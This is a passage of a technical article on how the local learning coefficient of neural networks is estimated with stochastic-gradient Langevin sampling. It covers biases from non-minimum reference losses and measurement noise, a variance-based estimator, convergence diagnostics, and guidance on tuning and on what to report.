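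## What goes wrong when the starting point is not a minimum or its loss is measured with noise?

The benchmark on linear networks started every chain at an exact minimum, where the loss can only rise. Researchers who track the LLC over training start chains at checkpoints, the weights saved at intervals during training. A checkpoint is usually not a minimum, so a chain that starts there can find weights with a lower loss. Because the estimator subtracts the loss at the starting point $w^*$, $\hat\lambda$ can then be negative, although the LLC itself is always positive.

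### What a slope does to the estimate

Suppose the loss near $w^*$ is exactly linear, $L(w^*) + g\cdot x$, where $x$ is the displacement from $w^*$ and $g$ is the gradient. This loss has no curvature and no minimum, so the estimate reflects the slope alone. The tempered posterior is

$$p(x) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\,g\cdot x - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2\right).$$

Completing the square turns this into a Gaussian with variance $1/\gamma$ in every direction, centred at $x = -n\beta g/\gamma$, where the slope and the pull balance. The average loss is therefore $n\beta\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$ below the loss at $w^*$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives

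$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma},$$

which Cai also derives. At $n\beta = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, a gradient of length 0.01 gives an estimate of −10, and a gradient of length 0.1 gives −1,000. A real chain takes time to slide down the slope. In a run too short for the pull to matter, the average displacement grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a longer run gives a more negative estimate.

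Slopes in a real network eventually bend. Along a direction with slope $g$ and curvature $h$, the loss has its minimum $g^2/2h$ below the starting point. If the pull is weak, the chain settles around that minimum, and the direction contributes

$$\frac12 - n\beta\,\frac{g^2}{2h}$$

to the estimate. The first term is the correct contribution of a quadratic direction. The second is $n\beta$ times the height of $w^*$ above the minimum. With $h = \gamma = 1$, $g = 0.1$ and $n\beta = 10{,}000$, the starting point is only 0.005 too high, but the direction contributes −49.5 instead of 0.5.

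A user can tell that something is wrong when the total is negative, but could not tell from the estimate alone if the same error had turned an LLC of 300 into 250.

### Negative estimates at saddle points

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, got negative estimates in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network uses 18 weights to compress six features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and at many critical points (weights at which the gradient is zero) the tips of some arrows form a regular polygon. During training, the weights stay near one critical point while the loss is almost constant, then move quickly to another with lower loss.

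The exact LLC is known for some of these points. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7, a pentagon variant has 0.0618 and 8.5, and the hexagon has 0.0482 and 8.5. Chen and colleagues estimated LLCs along 400 training runs, using 500-step chains with full gradients, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 1$. The estimates were negative at highly degenerate critical points, and non-negative values would have required further tuning. The estimates were still in the correct order, with lower values at more degenerate points.

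A critical point has no slope, so the linear formula can't explain these values. But a critical point can be a saddle, where the loss curves downwards in some direction. If the curvature there is $-k$, the formula for a quadratic bowl gives a contribution of

$$-\frac12\,\frac{n\beta k}{\gamma - n\beta k}$$

as long as $n\beta k$ is less than $\gamma$. For larger $k$ the pull can't hold the chain, which moves away until the loss bends upwards again. Watanabe's temperature for their 1,000 training examples is $n\beta \approx 145$, so with $\gamma = 1$ a downward curvature of 0.007 is enough. A downward curvature of 0.1 would magnify a small displacement about 29-fold in 500 steps. Ordinary training often moves on from these critical points to others with lower loss, and the chains probably did so too.

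An escape can also go unnoticed. If a chain started at the pentagon and settled at its variant, the estimate would be about $8.5 - 145 \times 0.0069 = 7.5$, which is close to the pentagon's LLC of 7. For a chain that moves to a point with an LLC of 8.5, the estimate would become negative only if the loss fell by more than about 0.06, which is plausible only from the critical points with the highest losses.

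This also weakens the evidence from the correct ordering. In this model, critical points with higher loss tend to have lower LLCs. The chain can also reduce the loss further from these points, which lowers the estimate for a different reason. The estimates could therefore be in the right order even if they mostly reflected how far the loss could still fall.

### Can a plateau count as a minimum?

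The same concern applies to the reinforcement-learning experiments of Elliott and colleagues, in which an agent learns to find a piece of cheese on a grid. During training, the agent plateaus on simple but suboptimal strategies, such as moving up or left at random. The LLC estimates, averaged over 25 networks, were 28, 126 and 329 in three successive phases, and the agent's strategy was optimal only in the last phase.

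They argue that the estimate makes sense near any local minimum of the regret, optimal or not, but their justification does not extend to arbitrary checkpoints. They associate each plateau with such a minimum, though it is less clear that the early plateaus are local minima, because training eventually leaves them. The theory does not justify interpreting the estimate as an LLC during the rapid drop between two plateaus. When the regret is estimated from recorded episodes, their theorem about suboptimal minima also needs a condition on how much the regret estimate fluctuates. They describe the exact-regret version, which does not need this condition, as the estimator's target.

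Elliott and colleagues also chose their settings, $\gamma = 200$ and $n\beta = 1{,}000$, to keep the chain from spending much of its time at a lower regret than $w^*$, which they describe as the sampler training the model. By the linear formula, a gradient $g$ still lowers the estimate by $5{,}000\lVert g\rVert^2$, so in the first phase a gradient of length 0.024 would be enough to lower it by 10%. The strong pull toward $w^*$ also makes the estimate leave out directions with curvature well below 0.2.

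To separate the LLC from the room for improvement, one of their checks repeated the estimates using only episodes with the cheese in the top-left corner. The second and third strategies are both optimal there, so a chain has almost no regret left to remove in either phase. The estimate still often spiked or changed trend at the transition, although it varied much more between networks. This supports the view that the estimates respond to something besides regret, but it doesn't show that their size is accurate.

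### How precisely must the reference loss be known?

Even if the starting point is an exact minimum, the user still has to measure its loss. At $n\beta = 10{,}000$, an error of 0.001 in this reference loss shifts the estimate by 10. If the losses of single examples have a standard deviation of 1, averaging over 1,000 random examples leaves an error of about 0.0316 in the reference loss, which shifts the estimate by about 316. At $n\beta = 30$, the same measurement error would shift the estimate by about 1.

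Computing the loss at $w^*$ over the whole training set removes this error, but the losses recorded along the chain remain noisy. In their runs on deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues kept the losses from 5,000 batches of 500 examples. If the loss had a standard deviation of 1 per example, the average of those losses would have an error of 0.0006. Multiplying by $n\beta = 72{,}400$ gives an error of 46 in the LLC estimate, which is negligible for an LLC in the hundreds of thousands but almost as large as an LLC of 50. Evaluating $w$ and $w^*$ on the same batches would help, because much of the noise would cancel in the difference.

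### Three references and two opposite trends

If $w^*$ is not a minimum, even its exact loss is the wrong reference. Cai compared three candidate reference losses on five networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with $n\beta = 10{,}000$. The first column of estimates below uses the checkpoint's own loss. The second uses the lowest loss on the retained part of the chain, and the third uses the lowest loss on the chain around the final network for every checkpoint. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

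| Epoch | Training loss | Checkpoint reference | Lowest loss on the chain | Final-network reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

Whether the estimate rises or falls during training depends on which reference loss is used. At epoch 1, using the checkpoint's loss as the reference gives an estimate of −3,161, because the sampler continued training the network and the average loss on the chain was 0.32 below the checkpoint's. Starting from the random weights at epoch 0, the sampler lowered the average loss from 2.30 to about 0.75.

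This error shrinks as training proceeds because the loss has less room to fall, so the estimate would tend to rise even if the LLC stayed the same. The error is limited because the training loss can't be negative, so a checkpoint with a loss of 0.070 is at most 0.070 above any minimum. Measured from the lowest loss available, the estimate could be anywhere from 253 to about 950 at epoch 40 and from 373 to about 540 at epoch 100. These ranges overlap, so the rise from 253 to 373 doesn't establish that the network became more complex.

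The lowest loss on the chain is a poor substitute, because a chain in a large network almost never gets near the bottom of the basin. At epoch 100, the lowest loss it recorded was about 0.045, compared with 0.016 at the checkpoint. In all three rows, the lowest loss was about four standard deviations below the average measured loss. The resulting estimate therefore depends more on the spread of the measured losses, including their noise, than on the depth of the basin.

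Noise also biases the estimate when the lowest recorded loss is used as the reference, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is usually too low. Cai showed this with the losses $u^2v^2$ and $u^2$, adding noise with standard deviation 0.00025 to each recorded loss. The correct estimates are close to one half, but using this reference gave 11.0 for both.

Using the final network as the reference avoids needing a separate one for each checkpoint, but it also counts the improvement from later training. Most of the 4,323 at epoch 1 reflects how little the network had been trained.

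### Estimating the LLC from the variance

The variance estimator that Cai uses avoids the reference loss altogether. Toru Imai proposed it in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019), as Cai recounts:

$$\hat\lambda_V = (n\beta)^2\operatorname{Var}[L_n(w)].$$

When the volume follows the power law $c\tau^\lambda$, the posterior's normalising constant $Z$ is proportional to $(n\beta)^{-\lambda}$. The variance is the second derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $n\beta$, so it equals $\lambda/(n\beta)^2$. Imai proved that the estimator converges to the LLC under the conditions of singular learning theory, with $\beta$ proportional to $1/\log n$.

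Along a direction with slope $g$ and curvature $h$, exact sampling gives a contribution of

$$\frac12\left(\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}\right)^2 + \frac{(n\beta)^2\gamma^2g^2}{(n\beta h+\gamma)^3}.$$

In the example with $h = \gamma = 1$, $g = 0.1$ and $n\beta = 10{,}000$, this is 0.50, whereas the usual estimator gave −49.5. The chain settles around the true minimum, and the variance does not depend on how far above that minimum the chain started.

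If the direction has no curvature, however, the formula reduces to $(n\beta)^2g^2/\gamma$, which is the same error as before with the opposite sign. A slope that continues across the whole sampled region therefore makes the usual estimate too low and the variance estimate too high. A positive value from the variance estimator does not rule out this error, because a variance is never negative.

### Separating real variation from noise

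The losses along a chain vary because the weights change and because each measurement uses a different random batch, and a plain variance includes both effects. If each recorded loss is the average of $N$ independent measurements with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise adds $(n\beta)^2\sigma^2/N$ to the estimate. In Cai's two toy losses, $\sigma$ was 0.002 and $N$ was 64, so the noise added 6.25 at $n\beta = 10{,}000$, about 12 times the quantity of interest.

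Cai's correction measures the noise by evaluating the loss repeatedly without moving the weights:

1. At each retained weight vector $w_m$, draw $N$ fresh batches and compute the loss on each.
2. Record the average $\bar L_m$ of these losses and their sample variance $s_m^2$. Since the weights have not moved, $s_m^2$ contains only noise.
3. Compute the sample variance of the averages $\bar L_m$ along the chain.
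4. Subtract the mean of $s_m^2/N$, and multiply the result by $(n\beta)^2$.

For any given sequence of weight vectors, the result is correct on average, even if the noise differs between vectors. The proof requires the loss to be measured on batches that are not used to update the weights. Lau and colleagues reuse the loss from the gradient batch, which would not meet this condition and would give only one measurement per vector.

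With $N = 2$, the corrected variance is essentially the covariance between the two measured losses, since independent noise does not make them rise and fall together.

| Toy loss | Plain variance estimate | Corrected estimate | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2$ | 6.83 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| $u^2v^2$ | 6.68 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The target for $u^2$ includes the known error from the finite step size, while the one for $u^2v^2$ assumes exact sampling. The averages are close to the targets, but the five runs on $u^2v^2$ had a standard deviation of 0.10. The correction is much less precise with fewer evaluations. With eight per weight vector, the standard deviation on $u^2v^2$ rose to 0.37. With two, the average itself was 1.83, partly because Cai replaced negative results with zero in the toy tests.

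### The correction on five digit classifiers

On the MNIST networks, correcting the variance estimate for noise changed its apparent trend during training. The plain estimate fell from 3,084 at epoch 1 to 801 at epoch 40 and 559 at epoch 100. The corrected estimate fell from 1,385 at epoch 1 to 180 at epoch 40, then rose to 228 at epoch 100. Noise accounted for 77.5% of the plain estimate at epoch 40. In all five networks, the corrected estimate reached its lowest value between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28% to 39%.

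All five networks had the same architecture, dataset and training settings, so it is unclear how well the result generalizes. The evidence comes from a single unreviewed preprint.

The repeated evaluations required 512 batches of 64 examples for each weight vector, or 32,768 evaluations, while a full pass through the training set would have required 60,000. Cai could have removed the evaluation noise entirely with less than twice the computation. The correction makes more sense for datasets too large for a full pass at every retained weight vector.

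It also does not remove the dependence on the sampled region. Cai set the standard deviation allowed by the pull to a multiple of the root-mean-square size of the network's weights. Doubling this standard deviation divides $\gamma$ by four.

| Radius, relative to typical weight size | Corrected estimate at epoch 40 | Change in plain estimate, epochs 40–100 | Change in corrected estimate, epochs 40–100 |
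|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | −346 | +5.5 |
| 1 | 180 | −242 | +48 |
| 2 | 463 | −8 | +101 |
| 4 | 840 | +76 | +53 |

The late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius, so it doesn't depend on one choice of radius. The size of the rise does depend on the radius, and the estimate at epoch 40 varies thirteenfold. Even at a radius of 1, the region is hardly local. Cai reports that the weights moved almost exactly as far as the pull alone would allow, so a typical sample was as far from the checkpoint as the checkpoint was from zero.

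The slope of the loss at the checkpoints may also have contributed to the rise. Cai computed the full gradient at each checkpoint and subtracted the linear change it predicts from the losses along the chain. At a radius of 1, the corrected estimate fell by an average of 65 between epochs 40 and 100, and it rose in only two of the five networks. The result varied widely between networks, and subtracting a straight line is a crude way to isolate curvature when the loss bends over such distances. Cai therefore treats the original rise as a property of the measurement at a stated radius and does not claim that the LLC rose.

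Repeated evaluation can't correct the samples' positions either. The gradients came from batches of 1,024 examples, with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ in the convention used here. With gradient noise of the usual strength ($\sigma^2 = h$) and a weak pull, the chain's variance along a direction of curvature 1 would be about 28% too large, which would inflate that direction's contribution to the variance estimate by about 63%. Gradient noise changes as a network learns to fit its examples, so this error can change between epochs 40 and 100 and produce a trend by itself.

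## How can a failed or badly tuned run be recognised?

The true LLC of a real network is unknown, so users have to detect failures from the run itself. Some failures are obvious, but others produce a smooth record and a plausible estimate.

### Failures that show in the output

A diverging chain usually returns "not a number" (NaN), but a finite result shows only that the chain did not escape during the run.

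Removing failed runs can also bias the average of those that remain. In experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier, Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once for each set of experiments and removed diverged runs and negative estimates by hand. They say that such cases were too rare to change their curves. With noisier estimates, removing the negative ones could raise the average substantially. For example, if estimates scatter around 20 with a standard deviation of 40, the average doubles to about 40.

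A chain's recorded loss often spikes before the chain diverges. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared plain SGLD with the RMSProp-preconditioned version on single attention heads of a small language model, at four step sizes from $10^{-4}$ to $3\times10^{-3}$. The preconditioned sampler produced fewer loss spikes and more consistent LLC curves over training. It returned NaN when its step size was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without an obvious warning. The true LLC of these heads is unknown, so the comparison doesn't show which sampler is more accurate.

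In deep linear networks, the preconditioned sampler's LLC estimates rose to orders of magnitude above half the parameter count once the step size passed a certain point. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider this abrupt failure an advantage because it reveals bad settings even when the true LLC is unknown. The Adam-like sampler got worse gradually, and its loss traces did not clearly show this.

The preconditioner probably explains the abruptness. It divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so the gradient moves every weight by roughly $\epsilon n\beta/2$ per step. Once that distance is too large, most weights overshoot together. In plain SGLD, by contrast, the steepest directions overshoot first. A direction at 90% of the stability limit contributes 5 to the estimate instead of 0.5, which is hard to notice in a total of 1,000.

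An estimate above half the parameter count, $d/2$, can't be the LLC of a minimum. It points to an unstable chain, a wrong reference loss or a move to a different basin, although at small $n\beta$ it can also be a correct finite-temperature value if the loss levels off away from $w^*$. In a large network, this limit is too high to catch most errors. For ten linear layers of width 1,000, $d/2$ is 5 million, while the LLC at the most degenerate weights is at most about 444,000 in the benchmark, so an estimate there could be eleven times too large and still be below $d/2$.

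A negative LLC estimate usually means that the chain found points with lower loss than $w^*$. Timaeus' *devinterp.slt* package reports the percentage of "negative steps", where the recorded loss is below the starting loss. These are normal when each loss is computed on a single batch. With an LLC of 1,000, $n\beta = 72{,}400$, batches of 500 and a per-example loss standard deviation of 1, about 38% of steps would be negative in a healthy run. The average loss over many steps is more informative.

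Lau and colleagues suggest correcting negative estimates with smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull. They warn that smaller steps and shorter chains reduce exploration, and that a stronger pull can overwhelm the loss. For difficult cases they advise keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10, lowering $\epsilon$ gradually, and lengthening the chain so that its loss still levels off. If $w^*$ is on a slope, stopping the chain sooner can produce a positive estimate that is still not meaningful.

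### Losses that have not levelled off

A chain started at a minimum begins with a loss that is too low and rises as the weights spread out. Lau and colleagues recommend adding steps until the loss stops rising and discarding everything before that point. They warn that even a slow upward slope can indicate a large underestimate.

Carroll and colleagues used the Geweke diagnostic to test for such slopes at 25 checkpoints of their small transformers. The diagnostic is the difference between the averages of the first 10% and the last 50% of the retained chain, divided by the standard error of that difference. Values between −2 and 2 normally indicate a sufficient burn-in. Most of their chains were far outside this range, but they disregarded the result because the trends looked too small to matter. They relied instead on the difference between the two averages as a percentage of the overall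 average. It was below 1% at 16 checkpoints and below 2% at 22, and the exceptions were the traces that also looked unconverged.

An estimate that drifts by only 1% between the two parts of the chain can still have a large error. At their settings, a direction of curvature 0.01 contributes 0.024 to the estimate, while a perfect sampler would give 0.484, about 20 times as much. Its contribution grows by about 32% between the two parts. If such directions supply 3.2% of the estimate and all others have settled, the total drifts by 1% but is 38% too low. The Geweke values may therefore have indicated a real problem.

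This calculation measures the drift relative to the excess loss. If the trace includes the loss at $w^*$, the same percentage drift is larger relative to the estimate. For example, if the loss at $w^*$ is 1 and the average excess is 0.1, a 1% drift in the recorded loss is 11% of the estimate.

### What a plateau shows

Very small and very large steps both cause errors, so many users look for a range in between where the estimate hardly changes. Carroll and colleagues ran a grid of step sizes $\epsilon$ and inverse temperatures $n\beta$ on a few training runs and checkpoints. For each $n\beta$, they plotted the estimate $\hat\lambda$ against $\epsilon$ and looked for a plateau. Among the settings on a plateau, they chose the largest $n\beta$, to get as close as possible to $n/\log n$, and then the largest $\epsilon$, to keep the chains short.

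The sweep led to $n\beta = 30$ and $\epsilon = 5\times10^{-5}$, with $\gamma = 0.01$. If $n$ counts all 153.6 million training sequences, the theoretical value of $n\beta$, $n/\log n$, is about 8 million, so the chosen value is still far below it. The sweep used 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 draws per chain, fewer than the final runs.

A plateau shows that the estimate is insensitive to the step size at the chosen chain length, which is a weaker property than being correct. Consider a quadratic bowl with 100 directions of curvature 10 and 400 of curvature 0.001. With exact gradients, $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and chains as long as those in the sweep, the expected estimates are:

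| $\epsilon$ | From the steep directions | From the shallow directions | $\hat\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 46.5 | 0.1 | 46.6 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 50.0 | 0.2 | 50.2 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 50.4 | 0.6 | 51.0 |
| $3\times10^{-4}$ | 51.1 | 1.8 | 52.9 |
| Perfect sampler | 50.0 | 150.0 | 200.0 |

The estimate changes by only 5% as the step size grows tenfold, but it is about a quarter of the value a perfect sampler would return. It plateaus because the sampler has settled along the steep directions but has hardly begun to spread along the shallow ones.

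Adding $n\beta$ to the sweep doesn't expose the error. At $n\beta = 300$, with every step size a tenth as large, the sampled estimates are almost the same as at the other temperature, so a user would see the same plateau at both. The perfect sampler's value, however, rises to about 244.

Changing the chain length is a better test if the change is large. At $\epsilon = 3\times10^{-4}$, doubling both the burn-in and the number of draws raises the estimate only from 52.9 to 54.7, which a user might dismiss as noise. Making the chains ten times as long raises it to 68. The shallow directions would need about 250,000 burn-in steps to reach 95% of their final variance.

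### Chains that agree without having mixed

Running several chains shows how much the estimate varies by chance. The Gelman–Rubin statistic, or $\hat R$, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them:

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{\text{variance of the chain averages}}{\text{average variance within a chain}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of draws per chain. Split $\hat R$ cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so that a drift within a chain also raises the result. A value near 1 means that the chains look alike. Carroll and colleagues applied the Gelman–Rubin statistic to their localized chains and cite 1.1 or 1.2 as the usual upper limit.

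The statistic works best when the chains start further apart than typical samples from the target distribution. If those chains then give similar results, their starting points probably no longer affect them. Chains for LLC estimation all start at $w^*$, so their results are similar at the beginning and can stay similar even if every chain is spreading too slowly.

In the example with the false plateau, at $\epsilon = 3\times10^{-4}$, split $\hat R$ for the loss is about 1.02, because the steep directions dominate the variation in the loss and have mixed well. For the position along a shallow direction, it is about 3.5, because each chain has covered a different small part of the range.

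A user could therefore also calculate $\hat R$ for the weights, or for random combinations of them. That test can be too strict, because positions along an exactly flat direction fail it until the pull has had time to act, even though they don't affect a bowl-shaped loss.

The effective sample size can similarly miss a large error. It is the number of independent draws that would determine the average as well as the $N$ recorded values do, and it equals $N/(1+2\sum_k\rho_k)$, where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between recorded values $k$ steps apart. In the same example, 1,000 recorded losses are equivalent to about 45 independent ones. This gives the estimate a standard error of about 1, which does not account for the shortfall of 147.

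*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* reports the standard error over 12 chains, each with its own noise and its own data for the sampler. This standard error includes more sources of random variation than it would if the chains shared batches, but it doesn't include any bias that all the chains share.

A more demanding comparison would start some chains at higher losses, for example by first sampling at a smaller $n\beta$. Steps can be larger at that setting, so the chains spread sooner along shallow directions. When $n\beta$ returns to its intended value, the loss falls in these chains and rises in those started at $w^*$. If both groups settle at the same loss, that is much stronger evidence of convergence than agreement among chains that all started at $w^*$.

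### The acceptance probability as a test of the step size

SGLD accepts every move, but a user can still calculate how often MALA, the version with an accept-or-reject step, would have accepted. For a move from $w$ to $w'$ and a target density $\pi$, the acceptance probability is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(w')\,q(w\mid w')}{\pi(w)\,q(w'\mid w)}\right), \qquad q(w'\mid w) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w'-w-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla\log\pi(w)\rVert^2}{2\epsilon}\right).$$

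Here $q$ is the probability density of proposing the move. For the true continuous diffusion, moves from $w$ to $w'$ and back would be equally common, so the ratio would be 1. The finite step size causes the departure from 1.

Lau and colleagues recommend a step size that gives an average acceptance between 0.9 and 0.95, calculated on perhaps one step in twenty. In their printed instructions, they give $\log\pi$ the wrong sign and swap the two densities, two errors that cancel in the density ratio but not in $q$. They also advise raising the step size when acceptance is too low and lowering it when acceptance is high, which is backwards.

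In a quadratic bowl with exact gradients, the logarithm of the ratio simplifies to $-\tfrac{\epsilon}{8}\sum_i H_i^2(u_i'^2-u_i^2)$, where $H_i$ is the total curvature along direction $i$. With many directions and small $\epsilon H_i$, the average acceptance is about

$$2\,\Phi\left(-\tfrac{s}{2}\right), \qquad s^2 = \tfrac{1}{16}\sum_i(\epsilon H_i)^3,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An acceptance of 0.9 corresponds to $\sum_i(\epsilon H_i)^3 \approx 1$, and 0.95 to about one quarter. If 1,000 equally steep directions dominate the sum, an acceptance of 0.9 means $\epsilon H = 0.1$, which makes the chain's variance 2.5% too large. With a million such directions the excess is only 0.25%. The recommended range therefore controls the finite-step error well in large networks.

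Because the curvatures are cubed, shallow directions are irrelevant to the acceptance. A chain that barely moves also has an acceptance close to 1. On the false plateau at $\epsilon = 3\times10^{-4}$, the acceptance is about 0.97, which would suggest that the step size could safely be larger.

Acceptance can also stay high when gradient noise biases the estimate. To save computation, one can use the same mini-batch for the losses and gradients at both ends of the move. The move then tends to lower that batch's loss, which raises the acceptance ratio. For example, with 10,000 directions of curvature 1, Lau and colleagues' settings for million-weight networks, and gradient noise of the usual strength, the logarithm of the ratio averages about +2.4. Acceptance is therefore almost 1, but each direction contributes 0.57 to the estimate instead of 0.5.

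The same-batch version needs about one extra gradient per check, which adds 5% to the computation if one checks every twentieth step. With a full dataset of a million examples, evaluating both ends takes as much computation as 4,000 ordinary steps with batches of 500.

Lau and colleagues calculated the average acceptance rate for every run on their deep linear networks. They used one step size for each size class, and some networks had much lower acceptance rates than the rest. The researchers attribute the low rates to differences in local geometry and warn that the estimates for those networks may be poor. Timaeus provides this calculation as an optional component, MalaAcceptanceRate.

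### Checks against the target distribution

None of these checks compares the samples directly with the tempered posterior. One way to do so uses Stein's identity, which holds for any smooth vector-valued function $f$ that does not grow too quickly:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\nabla\cdot f(w) + f(w)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(w)\right] = 0.$$

It follows from integration by parts and needs only the gradient of $\log\pi$, so the normalising constant can remain unknown. Setting $f(w) = w-w^*$ gives a version of the configurational temperature, one of two checks that Wenzel and colleagues applied to samplers for whole-network posteriors in 2020:

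$$T_C = \frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\left[(w-w^*)\cdot\left(n\beta\nabla L_n(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\right)\right].$$

Under the correct distribution, $T_C = 1$. The batch gradients that SGLD already computes can replace the full gradient without biasing the result, as long as each batch is independent of the current weights.

Squaring the SGLD update and averaging shows what moves $T_C$ away from 1. If $g$ is the total gradient used in each step, including its noise, and $\Delta$ is the average increase per step in the squared distance from $w^*$, then

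$$T_C = 1 + \frac{\epsilon}{4d}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2 - \frac{\Delta}{\epsilon d}.$$

This holds for a loss of any shape. The second term combines the errors from the finite step and the mini-batches, and the third measures how much further the chain has to spread out. The user can compute all the terms from the chain.

On the false plateau, $T_C$ is about 0.21 because 100 of the 500 directions have settled and the rest have hardly moved. This is the clearest warning among the averages considered so far. However, directions that spread too far can offset directions that have not spread enough, which is a reason to calculate $T_C$ separately for each layer. Exactly flat directions also lower $T_C$, so a low value shows that the chain has not reached its target, but not how much this affects $\hat\lambda$.

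Wenzel and colleagues' other check, the kinetic temperature, applies only to samplers that use momentum. It compares the average squared velocity of the weights with its correct value. Users of these samplers need both checks. For example, with small steps and exact gradients, the momentum update printed by Hitchcock and Hoogland gives velocities the correct variance, so the kinetic temperature is 1. But it doubles the variance of the positions in a quadratic bowl, so the configurational temperature is 2.

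The kernel Stein discrepancy replaces the single function $f$ with a large family of functions and measures the largest violation of the identity among them. A kernel, which is a similarity function between weight vectors, defines the family and allows the largest violation to be computed from a sum over all pairs of samples. The exact version needs a full-data gradient at every sample. The discrepancy can also miss errors in the proportions of samples from well-separated basins, and it tends to lose sensitivity in very high dimensions.

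*Efficient and generalizable tuning strategies for stochastic gradient MCMC* (2023) tests several Stein-based discrepancies, on simulated and real data, as criteria for choosing a sampler's settings. For a network with millions of weights, a practical compromise might be to apply Stein's identity to a few chosen functions, such as the displacement within each layer.

### A tuning procedure

Timaeus describes LLC estimation as "more of an art than a science" in its library's list of known issues, and refers users to notebooks on diagnostics and calibration. *Accurate Large-sample Uncertainty Quantification using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* derives tuning guidance for a related purpose by analysing the algorithm step by step rather than with a continuous-time approximation, which it argues can be inaccurate with large batches, large learning rates or imperfect models.

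For LLC estimation, a reasonable procedure combines the sweep of Carroll and colleagues with the tests that would have exposed the false plateau:

1. Measure the loss and its gradient at $w^*$ on the full dataset, or on a large fixed sample. A sizeable gradient is a warning that the estimate may not describe a minimum.
2. Choose several checkpoints from across training, including the first and last that matter for the study, and sweep $\epsilon$ and $n\beta$ on all of them. Timaeus' *devinterp package* automates this with a tool called EpsilonBetaAnalyzer, whose default range for $\epsilon$ runs from $10^{-6}$ to 0.01.
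3. Reject settings that cause NaN values or repeated spikes at any of these checkpoints. From the plateau, take the largest $n\beta$ and then the largest $\epsilon$.
4. Rerun a few checkpoints with chains ten times as long, and separately with half the step size. If the longer chains give clearly higher estimates, shallow directions are still spreading.
5. Calculate the acceptance probability and $T_C$, and compare chains by their losses and by their positions.
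6. Fix the settings and run several chains at every checkpoint, recording the losses on data that the sampler does not use for its gradients.

With the settings of Carroll and colleagues, step 4 would mean running chains of 40,000 steps. By the end, the chains would have spread substantially in directions with curvature as low as about 0.017, instead of about 0.17. At their temperature, the default step size of 0.01 in the sampler that Timaeus documents would be a poor choice, because the chain would be unstable in any direction with curvature above about 13.

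If longer chains keep giving higher estimates, one option is to strengthen the pull until it acts within the burn-in. For a burn-in of $T_b$ steps, $\gamma$ must be at least about $3/(\epsilon T_b)$, which is 24 for the settings of Carroll and colleagues. Shallow directions then stop counting towards the estimate because of a stated $\gamma$ rather than an arbitrary stopping time. The estimate describes a smaller region, but one that a chain with that burn-in can sample.

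Two published configurations are examples of fully reported settings. The second comes from a transformer with 15 million weights, trained to predict patterns of occupied sites on a lattice.

| Setting | Carroll and colleagues | *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | SGLD | RMSProp-preconditioned |
| $n\beta$ | 30 | 50 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.01 | 0.5 |
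| $\epsilon$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-7}$ (nominal) |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 256 |
| Burn-in steps | 2,500 | 9,728 |
| Draws per chain | 1,500 | 512 |
| Chains | 8 | 12 |

The lattice study also reports the preconditioner's stability constant, 0.001, and its decay rate, 0.99. Readers need the stability constant to estimate how many steps the chain requires. It limits the actual step size of any weight to about $10^{-4}$, so along a direction where only the pull toward the trained weights constrains the chain, reaching 95% of the final variance would take at least 60,000 steps, about six times the length of the run.

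### What to report with an estimate

A reader needs the following to judge an LLC estimate or repeat it:

- the product $n\beta$, the value of $\gamma$, and the formula for the pull
- the sampler, the step size with its convention, and the range of actual step sizes if the sampler is preconditioned
- the batch size, burn-in, number of draws and number of chains
- how the loss at $w^*$ and the losses along the chain were measured, and on how many examples
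- the size of the gradient at $w^*$
- the average excess loss and the typical distance of the samples from $w^*$, which show what region the chain explored
- the spread between chains, and the number of runs that diverged, gave negative estimates or were left out
- the estimates from much longer chains and from smaller steps, for at least a few checkpoints
- how the settings were chosen, and whether they were the same for all the networks compared

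## Do findings about real networks survive a change of settings?

Users of real networks have no true LLC to compare against, but they can still check whether a conclusion holds when the settings, the sampler or the random seed used for training changes. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) compared LLC estimates with measures of degeneracy that take less compute. The table lists the values they used for one transformer alongside those of four other studies.

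| Study | Networks | $\epsilon$ | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Steps per chain | $\gamma/n\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | small transformers | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 30 | 0.01 | 4,000 | 0.0003 |
| Hitchcock and Hoogland | deep linear | swept | 72,400 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.00001 |
| *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* | modular arithmetic | $10^{-4}$ | 30 | 5 | at least 700 | 0.17 |
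| *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* | 15M-weight transformer | $10^{-7}$ (nominal) | 50 | 0.5 | 10,240 | 0.01 |
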